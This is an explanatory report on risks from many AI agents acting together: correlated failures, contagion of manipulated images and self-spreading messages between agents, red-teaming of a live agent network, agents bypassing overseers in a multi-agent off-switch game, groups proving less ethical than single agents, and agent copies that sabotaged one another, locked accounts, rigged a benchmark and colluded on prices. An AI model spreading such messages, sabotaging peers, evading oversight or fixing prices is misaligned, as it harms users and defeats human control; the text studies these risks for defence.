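### Blocks, charges and pages written for agents

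Website owners have started to turn automated visitors away. TechnologyChecker reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 37% of crawler requests received the kind of error that sites use to refuse access, up from 14% a year earlier. Some of these errors only mean that a page doesn't exist, but missing pages are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) has by default blocked training crawlers and agents from pages with advertisements on sites that newly join its network, though site owners can change this setting. It defines an agent as automated activity on a person's behalf in real time, so the block also stops a customer's assistant from reading a page that the customer could easily open. This gives developers a reason to make their agents look like people.

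Stricter checks then catch people as well. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot-detection systems mistakenly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. By HUMAN Security's estimates, about 50 of every 100 visits come from people and 2 from agents. A check that wrongly stops 7% of people would stop 3 or 4 of those 50 and catch at most 2 agents. That makes it a poor way to control agents, though it might still be worthwhile for a site that wants to stop the 48 visits from other bots.

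Identity checks would let a site admit agents it trusts, but impostors can claim a trusted name. Abu-Fadel describes a survey by Fingerprint, a company that sells device identification, of 300 leaders in US financial services. Of those surveyed, 79% said they had detected malicious bots posing as legitimate AI assistants or search crawlers. Although 95% were confident they could tell the difference, only 45% reported catching and stopping impostors in real time. The main fear for 40% was losing customers by blocking real assistants.

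Charging for access deals with the cost of requests more directly. At one cent a page, reading 20 pages would cost an agent's developer 20 cents and reading 5,000 would cost $50, so the developer would have a reason to make the agent search more selectively. Prince favours a similar system, in which people use the web for free and bots pay, according to InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online* (2026).

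So far, AI companies mostly pay through negotiated licences. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements with publishers since 2023, but they don't expect current licensing to fully replace the revenue publishers have lost. Large publishers also have much more bargaining power than people who run small websites. Charging bots only works if a site can identify them, so it has the same problems as detection.

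A fee could also restore the filter in the grant example. If an application cost $50 on top of the $3 for the agent, weak applicants would expect to lose money, so they would stay away. Strong applicants who couldn't spare $50 would stay away too. This may be acceptable for a research fund, but a benefits office could hardly charge people to claim money they need to live on.

Other organisations are making agents easier to serve. Osmonbekov reports that about a quarter of developers now design their APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, mainly for agents. Some websites send bots a plain-text version of each page, and Cloudflare's *AI Insights* tracks how much smaller these responses are. Plain-text pages reduce the load per request but may increase the number of requests. If a plain page takes half the resources to send and agents read three times as many pages, the total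 load still rises by half. Rudy Yang, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, expects a cycle in which easier access attracts more agents, which leads companies to build more for them.

### Agents on the other side of the desk

An institution can use agents too. If arrivals at the desk in the first example rise tenfold, from 95 to 950 an hour, and agents also raise its capacity tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the average time falls from 12 minutes to 1.2. Cheap agents therefore don't make cases take longer if they increase the desk's capacity as much as they increase the number of cases.

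The company that He and colleagues studied did something like this when AI tools took over much of its code review. Academic conferences have tried it too. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports on trials of AI reviews at two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. In these trials, 92% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. At a third conference, AAAI, most participating authors found AI reviews useful and preferred them to human ones.

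These are authors' opinions, and an author who likes a review may misjudge whether it was right. Feedback that improves papers before people read them can save reviewers' time, but it might also encourage more submissions. The trials didn't show which effect is larger.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested quality more directly by asking 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only about half of the panel's criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings in new points, but a panel of only AI reviewers would miss much of what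 people notice.

Reading submissions faster also can't recover information they no longer contain. If a strong applicant and a weak one both have agents write their proposals, a sorting agent has the same polished text to go on as a human reviewer. Agents help most where they can check something other than the text. For example, a security report can include a short program that triggers the flaw, and an agent can run it before a volunteer has to look. A grant proposal can't be tested this way, because nobody can run the project in advance.

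## How one fault comes to affect thousands of agents

The agents in the last section caused trouble by arriving in large numbers, even when each did its job correctly. Numbers also matter when an agent gets something wrong, because thousands of others may get it wrong too.

Suppose a shop's page shows a monthly instalment in large type, and a model mistakes it for the full price. A thousand shopping agents that run on this model open the page, and they all make the same mistake. This is a correlated failure. It requires no contact between the agents, because they all share the model's weakness.

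Now suppose that only one agent misreads the page and records the wrong price in a file that other agents use. The error spreads by contagion when those agents, which might have read the page correctly themselves, trust the file and copy the price into their own files. Cutting the links between agents would stop this error from spreading, but it wouldn't help the thousand agents that each misread the page on their own.

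### Ten failures a day, or five hundred at once

Imagine 1,000 agents that each fail on 1% of days, so that an average of ten fail per day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is about 3. Nearly every day then has between 4 and 16 failures. If the agents share weaknesses, the average is still ten, but the number can vary far more:

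standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

Here *n* is the number of agents, *p* is each agent's chance of failing, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' failures. *ρ* is 0 if one agent's failure doesn't change another's chance of failing, and 1 if they always fail together.

| Agents | Average failures | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if *ρ* = 0.5 |
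|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 70 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 70,000 |

A correlation of about 0.5 could arise if, on one day in 50, a confusing page appears that half of the agents misread, and nothing goes wrong on other days. The average is still ten failures a day, but each day has either none or about 500. Staff who can fix 100 failures a day would always keep up if the agents failed independently, but here they would leave about 400 customers waiting on the first bad day.

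The operator may also have a false sense of safety before a bad day. About 55% of months pass without one, and in those months the agents look perfect.

Adding more copies doesn't average this risk away. With independent agents, the standard deviation falls from 0.3% of the group at 1,000 agents to 0.01% at a million. When *ρ* is 0.5, it stays at about 7% regardless of the number of agents. By the formula that Bertalanič and Fortuna use for teams, 1,000 agents with this correlation are equivalent to only about two independent ones. Insurers have the same problem with floods. Insuring more houses spreads the risk of house fires, but if all the houses are in one valley, each new policy adds to the cost of the same flood.

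### Copies that choose alike

The correlation in the example is invented, but Anthropic's experiments show how similarly copies can behave in similar situations. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same name for their code, Anthropic describes agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to one another. Each player in this game earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, but all of them earn more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

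Some decision theorists argue that a player facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. These agents all made the same choice, but it hurt all of them.

Similarity can also be useful when agents only need to agree, as drivers do about which side of the road to use. Similarity causes trouble when agents need to do different things, such as choosing separate names for their code, or when their shared choice is a mistake. Anthropic expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would, and expects a system to be more prone to sudden collapse when all its agents make the same bet.

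A mistake may also depend on something in the environment that few agents have encountered before. Anderson gives the example of an AI company's main codebase, which many agents read. If some feature of the codebase leads one agent to misbehave, it may do the same to every other agent that comes across it. This scenario is hypothetical, and how strongly the agents' mistakes would be correlated depends on why the feature had that effect.

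### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. By analogy, researchers speak of algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan show that such a monoculture can do harm even if the algorithm never breaks down and is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

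Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, which contains one excellent candidate among many ordinary ones. Each firm's own recruiter picks out this candidate 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter. Both firms can also buy the same screening tool, which ranks the candidate first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

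| How the firms choose | One of them hires the excellent candidate | Each firm's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 75% | 37.5% |
| One uses the tool, the other its recruiter | 80% | 45% with the tool, 35% with the recruiter |
| Both use the tool | 72% | 36% |

Each firm does better with the tool, whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Both then have a lower chance of hiring the candidate they want than if they had both kept their recruiters. Two recruiters would give the firms two independent attempts to spot that candidate, but the tool gives both firms the same ranking, so whichever hires second gets the runner-up.

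The loss here is small, and may be small more generally. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in hiring markets of this kind when firms follow shared advice or their own interests. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in such markets, but leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

Overall welfare doesn't measure how losses are distributed among applicants. If a shared tool wrongly ranks someone near the bottom, they will get the same result at every firm that uses it, whereas an applicant overlooked by one recruiter may impress the next. A model of hiring also leaves out the harm done when many failures arrive at once, as they did when they overwhelmed the staff in the earlier example.

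### When a fault passes from agent to agent

As with agents that copy themselves, a fault can spread through a whole group only if each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average. But a fault can spread faster than agents can copy themselves, because the other agents are already running and the fault only has to reach them.

Suppose one agent in a population of a million holds a false belief, and every affected agent passes it to one new agent in each round of messages. The number of affected agents doubles each round, so the belief reaches the whole population within 20 rounds. After ten rounds, half of the time available for stopping the spread has passed, but only about 1,000 agents, or 0.1%, are affected. In practice, the last few rounds would go more slowly, because many messages would reach agents that already held the belief.

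According to *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a fault spreads if each affected agent meets more than roughly 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of passing the fault on at each meeting. If *p* is 5%, the threshold is about 20 others. A fault that seldom passes between two agents can therefore still spread if the agents have enough contacts.

A few agents with many contacts can be enough to spread a fault widely. Suppose 1,000 agents are connected at random, with four links each, and a fault has a 10% chance of passing along a link. An agent that receives the fault has three other links, so it passes the fault to 0.3 agents on average, and the fault dies out. If ten of the agents have 100 links each instead, about one link in five leads to one of these hubs, which has 99 other links to pass the fault along. The average rises to about 2.2, and the fault spreads. If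 the operator can prevent just the ten hubs from passing it on, the average falls back below one and the fault dies out again.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) tests a more general version of this calculation. The first step is to measure how likely an agent is to share an item, given how many of its contacts have already shared it. A formula then uses this measurement to predict how far the item will spread through a network, and the predictions closely match full simulations with language-model agents. Hubs, the agents with the most contacts, affect the result most, so an operator could audit them first. When agents run on several models, each model needs its own measurement.

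Testing how individual agents respond to their neighbours can therefore help predict what a network will do. However, the simulated agents saw only how many contacts had shared an item, and the networks were artificial. The formula is also less accurate when an agent's contacts tend to be connected to one another, as they often would be in a company.

### A million agents on one model

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) was an early demonstration of large-scale contagion among AI agents. The researchers simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that can read images. In every round, the agents formed random pairs in which one asked a question and the other answered. The questioner chose an image from its memory and shared it with its partner, which stored it. The researchers planted one manipulated image in a single agent's memory. They had designed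 the image to make agents select it and then behave harmfully. Within 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the million agents were behaving harmfully.

Let *β* be the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to a partner without it, and let *γ* be the chance that an agent loses the image in a given round, for example because newer images push it out of memory. If *c* is the share of agents that have the image, it changes by about

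*βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

per round. The 2 is there because an agent asks the question only half the time. The image spreads if *β* is more than twice *γ*, and the share then settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. For example, if *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.1, about 75% of agents end up with the image. If *γ* is 0.4 or higher, it disappears.

An imperfect defence can therefore work if agents lose the image quickly enough compared with how often they pass it on. Having more agents gives little protection. Gu and colleagues calculate that if agents always pass the image on and never lose it, affecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than affecting a million.

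All the agents used the same model, so an image that worked on one worked on the rest. A shared weakness also helps contagion, because each contact is more likely to succeed. But this result is from 2024, with a weak model and agents that had to exchange images in every round. It shows how fast a fault can spread under favorable conditions, and present-day agents may be much harder to affect.

### How well newer agents resist

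Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for messages that current agents would adopt and pass on. They had a language model write candidates and repeatedly revise the ones that spread best. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief and the task of spreading it. They counted another agent as affected only if, at the end of the experiment, its own notes clearly argued for the belief.

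Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread among agents on most models. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Beliefs rarely spread when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

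In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their contexts after each meeting, so a message could survive only in their files. The researchers tested messages containing instructions that ranged from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The best messages kept spreading at a fairly steady rate from one meeting to the next.

How often agents passed the message on depended heavily on where they stored it. In 88% of cases, the agent stored it in a file that its software loads as part of its standing instructions, and then passed it on successfully 55% of the time. Agents that stored it in another file succeeded only 17% of the time, mostly because they never tried. The overall success rate was therefore about 50%, so by the 1/*p* rule an agent would need to meet more than about two others for the message to spread.

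The conditions favoured the spread of these messages. The agents were mostly idle, each met a partner at once, and the researchers had tuned the messages to the two models they mainly tested. When agents had tasks to do, those carrying a message often kept working and didn't pass it on. Agents also treated messages with more suspicion when the setting appeared to be a social network. In a simulated social network, the same method failed to produce messages that spread, except for one moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash that relied partly on ordinary malicious software.

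The most effective defence was a short warning in an agent's instructions that some ideas can spread themselves. The warning made agents almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers designed to overcome it. Some of the warned agents also persuaded their partners to delete the message.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread messages of this kind but no evidence that any had been very successful. This evidence comes from the field, but from only one network. Anderson agrees that the risk looks easy to mitigate for now, but suggests that the weak results may be partly because messages that would arise naturally are hard to simulate. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, some agents gave their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

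False reports can also spread between agents without any instruction to pass them on. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could discover this only by noticing contradictions. When the scout lied often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent that acts on a false report may repeat it to others, so better detection of false reports should also reduce contagion.

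### What changes on the way

Messages usually change as they pass from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues had an older model rewrite texts repeatedly, and the share of facts that remained correct fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining facts on average, so a test with only one rewrite would have found a small loss. The facts were lost without anyone trying to corrupt them. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but even a 1% loss per rewrite would remove about a fifth of the facts after 20 rewrites.

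The same process can weaken a harmful message. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, agents often made a belief more acceptable when they retold it in their own words. For instance, a message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the agents' computer system. The diluted version could still spread, but it no longer carried the original belief. Messages with instructions to copy them exactly lasted longer because they left less room for change.

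Some influences survive rewording and leave no visible trace. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used odd associations inside models. For example, favouring a certain three-digit number can make a given model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They told one agent to favour such a number and share this preference, then passed the conversation along a chain of six agents. Later agents named the associated animal as their favourite more often, even after the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned it.

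The effect weakened with distance. With an average number of this kind, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as it did without conversation, and the sixth did so 3.1 times as often. Part of the increase came from talking about numbers at all, since random numbers also raised the rate. For the sixth agent, the specially chosen numbers raised the rate significantly more than random ones for only three of the ten animals tested.

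The researchers also looked for numbers that made agents more or less truthful. In a chain of three agents, accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points between the best and worst numbers. These were small models from 2024, so the practical danger may be slight. But a filter that searches messages for harmful content would miss these numbers, because a number on its own is harmless.

### A test on a live network

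Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a more realistic test. Researchers attacked an internal platform where over 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been posting, sending messages and trading for weeks. The agents ran on several versions of GPT and had different instructions and memories. The platform made them wait 30 minutes between posts and restricted the tools of agents with poor reputations.

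In one attack, the researchers sent one agent in a group of six a single request for private data about its owner, with an instruction to pass the request on. The request reached all six agents, and each disclosed data and chose the next recipient by itself. The request then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached limits on how much they could do. By then it had caused over 100 calls to the models, at the owners' expense.

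In another attack, the researchers induced a reputable agent to post a false accusation against a different agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. One agent objected and received more downvotes than upvotes.

Agents that tried to check a claim could also go wrong. The researchers set up three accounts that each asked an agent for information about its contacts and named the other two as independent confirmation. Many agents complied. One attacker controlled all three accounts, so their agreement was worth no more than a single statement. The problem is less extreme when three copies of one model confirm one another's answers, but their agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks.

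The agents developed a defence that the researchers had not planned. A few agents began to warn others about suspicious content on the same forum where the false accusation had spread. One wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post, and other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents adopted the same norms before they had faced an attack.

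The test shows that such attacks can work on a running network with recent models, but Microsoft Research gives no success rates, and the worm-like message passed through only six agents. There was also no comparison network, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings reduced the attacks' success.

### Using different models

An operator can reduce correlated failure by splitting the work among different models. Suppose the 1,000 agents in the first example run on five models, 200 on each, and that failures on one model are unrelated to failures on another. The average is still ten failures a day, but the standard deviation falls from 70 to about 32. A confusing page now stops about 100 agents instead of 500, which the staff can handle. However, each model has its own kind of confusing page, so bad days come about once in ten days instead of once in 50.

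The benefit shrinks if the models share weaknesses. If the correlation between agents on different models is 0.25, the standard deviation falls only to about 55. Models from different companies do seem to share some weaknesses. All three models in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop favoured the top row, though they preferred different columns. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' paired meetings, GPT-5.4 was about as easy to affect as Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the instructions on. When the researchers asked models from various companies to write self-spreading messages, most used the same themes, such as consciousness and persistence. None of these results measures this correlation for everyday mistakes like misreading a price.

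Using several models can also lower quality. If one model fails 1% of the time and four others fail 2%, splitting the work evenly among all five raises the average from 10 failures a day to 18. The operator has to test and update five models, and an attacker who needs to compromise only one has five to try. Agents with different habits may also coordinate worse, as the drivers trained on American and Indian rules did in Hammond and colleagues' experiment. With a single model, the developer can fix a weakness in every copy with one update.

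The case for using a different model is strongest when one agent checks another. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of tasks and an independent monitor misses 5% of those errors. One task in 2,000 then goes wrong unnoticed. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and overlooks half of its errors, the rate is one in 200. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models, ideally from different families, and notes that using different families is still unusual.

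Mixing models can also reduce contagion, since a message may work on only some of them. The associations that Weckbecker and colleagues used are specific to each model, although an agent on another model might still pass the number along without being affected. But mixing can make contagion worse. If all the agents run on a model that resists a message, switching half of them to a more susceptible model allows the message to spread among that half.

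### Limiting and filtering contact

An operator can limit contagion by reducing the number of contacts between agents or the chance that each contact passes something on. Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many times agents can forward a message and how fast they can send messages, and quarantining agents that may be spreading something. For example, if every agent that gets a message sends it to three others, a limit of three steps confines it to 40 agents, while a limit of ten could let it reach over 88,000.

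The same limit stops useful messages, including warnings, after 40 agents. On Microsoft's platform, agents learned from one another's posts to refuse attacks, and closing the forum to stop the false accusation would have prevented that too. Sending everything through one coordinator makes messages easier to inspect, but Weckbecker and colleagues expect networks with such a hub to be particularly vulnerable if the hub itself goes wrong.

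Filters and warnings leave the links in place. A warning takes almost no resources, and in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests it worked better than anything else tried, but it may make agents too suspicious to use good information. In the hidden-profile tasks, a group could succeed only if it believed the one member with the decisive fact. Anthropic points out that just making agents more or less trusting would reduce one of these problems and worsen the other.

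A filter can also bring back correlated failure. If every link uses the same filter, a message that gets past it once can get past it everywhere, and if the filter wrongly blocks an important update, no agent receives it. Using several different filters reduces this risk but takes more computing power, and it blocks more legitimate messages if any single filter can reject a message.

Prevention matters because cleaning up afterwards is difficult. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once many agents carry a self-spreading message, the operator may have to reset nearly all of them at once. If ten of 1,000 agents still carry the message after a reset and each passes it to one other agent per round, it could reach most of the group again in about seven rounds.

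## How agents that behave well alone can do harm together

A group of agents can do harm even when testing each agent alone would find nothing wrong. This differs from contagion, in which at least one agent goes wrong and the fault spreads to others.

Suppose a company lets each of ten agents spend up to $100 from an account that holds $500. Each agent spends $90, which is within its limit and would not overdraw the account by itself, but together they overdraw it by $400. Researchers say that a safety property does not compose when it holds for each agent acting alone but can fail for the group.

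Some safety properties of individual agents also hold for the group. If no agent ever deletes a file, the group never deletes one either, because the rule concerns single actions and the agents still follow it when others are present. Keeping a shared account from being overdrawn is different because the balance depends on the total that all the agents spend. A property can also fail because the presence of other agents changes what each one does. For example, an agent that asks for permission when it is alone may stop asking if it expects another agent to act first.

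### Two agents and one off switch

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies when an agent would have a reason to be corrigible. In the paper's model, an agent can act, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off.

Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, and the agent doesn't know which. Acting is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 5 on average, because they will allow the action if it is worth +10 and stop it if it is worth −8. An agent that is unsure what the person wants therefore does better by leaving the decision to them.

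Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to several agents and to a person who sometimes chooses wrongly. The person approves an action worth *u* with probability

*e*^(*u*/*β*) / (*e*^(*u*/*β*) + 1)

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. If *β* is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. Suppose the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent prefers to wait if

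|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*)

An agent will go ahead without asking if it is confident enough that the action is good, because it expects the harm from the person's mistakes to outweigh the benefit of the person's knowledge. When *σ* and *β* are both 1, the agent waits if *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with *σ* and *β* both equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the result is worth 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each cell of the table lists the value agent 1 expects, then the value agent 2 expects.

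| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 does best by asking (0.49 compared with 0.48 for launching). The same is true of agent 2 if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so both agents are corrigible alone. But if agent 2 asks, agent 1 does better by launching (0.41 compared with 0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 compared with 0.03). Both launching is the only Nash equilibrium, a combination in which neither agent would gain by changing only its own choice. Both agents expect to do worse in it than if they had both asked.

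The agents launch because asking would let the manager run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to lose money. If agent 2 has already launched, agent 1 expects its own campaign to add 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48), or about 0.38. This is less than the 0.48 it expects when alone, but sharing the budget also reduces its uncertainty, so it prefers to ask only if it expects to gain at most 0.16, down from 0.5 when alone.

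If the two campaigns' values added up, each would contribute the same amount whatever the other agent did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together. But small departures from additivity can break this result. Suppose both agents agree that each campaign is worth 0.4 alone, and that running both brings a bonus of 0.15. If one agent launches, the other expects its own campaign to add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it launches too.

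Sometimes the outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does better by making the same choice as the other. With these payoffs, a system should act if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act.

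These are proofs and illustrations about idealised decision-makers, not measurements of language-model agents. In the advertising example, the agents choose at the same moment and know each other's beliefs, and the margins are as small as 0.01. The problem also depends on the manager making mistakes, because if the manager always made the best choice, asking would never be worse than launching. Finally, the agents must be able to bypass the manager, so the firm could avoid the problem with software that runs no campaign without approval.

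### The same model, alone and in an organisation

Experiments with language models give more direct evidence. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups of agents that ran on the same model and worked in different roles towards a common goal.

In ten of the tasks, the agents wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law, for example by discriminating against borrowers. In the other two, the agents wrote software whose commercial goal conflicted with people's interests. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when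 treatment cost eight times as much as discharging a patient.

With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A language model graded the ethics of the business proposals from 1 to 7, using principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. They refused more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were left out. Human raters also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for groups.

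The transcripts suggest that splitting up the work was part of the problem. An agent working alone had the whole proposal in its context and always considered ethics, while an agent that only had to prepare financial projections usually didn't. When an agent in a group did raise an ethical concern, other agents often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one software run, an agent approved a plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, even though it had written a more balanced program.

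A group can be much less likely to refuse a task than any of its members. Suppose five agents receive a harmful task, and each refuses 30% of the time, independently of the others. If the rest carry on whenever some refuse, the group turns the task down only when all five refuse, which happens about 0.2% of the time. If a single refusal could stop the work, the group would turn it down 83% of the time. Copies of one model would probably refuse together more often than independent agents, so the difference between the group and a single agent would be smaller.

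The results also depend on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, though single GPT-4.1 agents already scored low on ethics, which left less room for a group to do worse.

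*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that how agents are connected matters more than how well each is aligned (how closely its behaviour fits what people intend). It reports that changing only the order of the agents' roles can greatly change what a group decides. Shen and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with that argument as a general rule. They tried 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that the structure made little difference, whereas a newer model nearly closed the gap in two of three settings. The order may matter more when each agent speaks once, after reading everything said before, than when agents exchange emails over many turns.

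Adding reviewers doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a follow-up to Shen and colleagues' work, reports that groups often still behaved differently from a single agent when members reviewed one another's work or shared a group chat. Agents tended to stay within their assigned roles. Developers usually want this, but it can leave no agent responsible for the safety of the whole. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar failure when one agent divides a task and hands the parts to others. Models that refuse harmful requests when asked directly can still cause harm together this way, including through the tools they use.

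Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so their results don't show how often groups behave worse in ordinary work. They also took their ethical standard from what the developer had published, and their human raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics or law.

### Three copies, one codebase

In those organisations, the agents at least shared a goal. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which agents had conflicting instructions. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite a Python program on a machine they could all reach. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

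An agent working alone could have rewritten the program without conflict. In the experiment, agents on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another's accounts and disguised their own code as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the conflicts by how they ended: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent stopped taking part, all three agents accepted a truce, or the conflict was still unsettled when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or remained unsettled.

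Mythos 5 agents often reached a truce, but in some runs one agent harmed the others by locking them out and only later restoring their access. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, but two hours of sabotage could seriously damage a program that customers were using.

A truce could also leave users with an outcome they hadn't agreed to. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent assigned to use Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other agents abandoned their users' instructions. In many successful truces, agents instead explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, so that someone with authority could decide.

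Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but doesn't say how common that behaviour is. A company might avoid much of the conflict by allowing only one agent at a time to change the program. Some agents in the experiment had administrator rights, which made it easy to lock others out.

### Sellers that stop competing

Conflict wastes effort, but agents that get along too well can also cause harm. In another experiment, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers compete by setting prices. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

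In the simplest version of this game, customers always buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting one another until the price is close to 10 and nobody makes much profit. Sellers that expect to meet again may avoid this. Suppose *n* sellers charge the same high price and share the profit equally. A seller that charges slightly less takes the whole market for one round and earns about *n* times its usual profit, but then the others cut their prices and nobody makes a profit after that.

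If there is a fixed chance of another round after each one, keeping the price high pays as long as

expected number of rounds ≥ *n*

counting the current round. Three sellers need an expected three rounds, and eight need eight. Having more sellers therefore makes it harder to keep prices up in this model.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would destroy everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they watched a public board and matched one another's prices to the penny.

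The explicit agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are harder to interpret, because sellers with equal costs may also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. To tell collusion from competition, we would need to know how far prices stayed above 10. Anthropic doesn't report this, how many games it ran, or whether eight agents colluded as readily as three.

Before language-model agents existed, pricing programs could already learn to avoid competition. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs, and then they all gradually returned to higher prices. The higher margins at German petrol stations that adopted pricing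 algorithms suggest that something similar can happen in real markets.

Those simulated sellers needed many rounds to learn this. Language-model agents may need far fewer, because they have learned about price wars from their training text and can propose an agreement in words. However, Anthropic's sellers all had the same costs, and a real market may have new competitors and authorities that punish price-fixing.

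### The attack on Hugging Face

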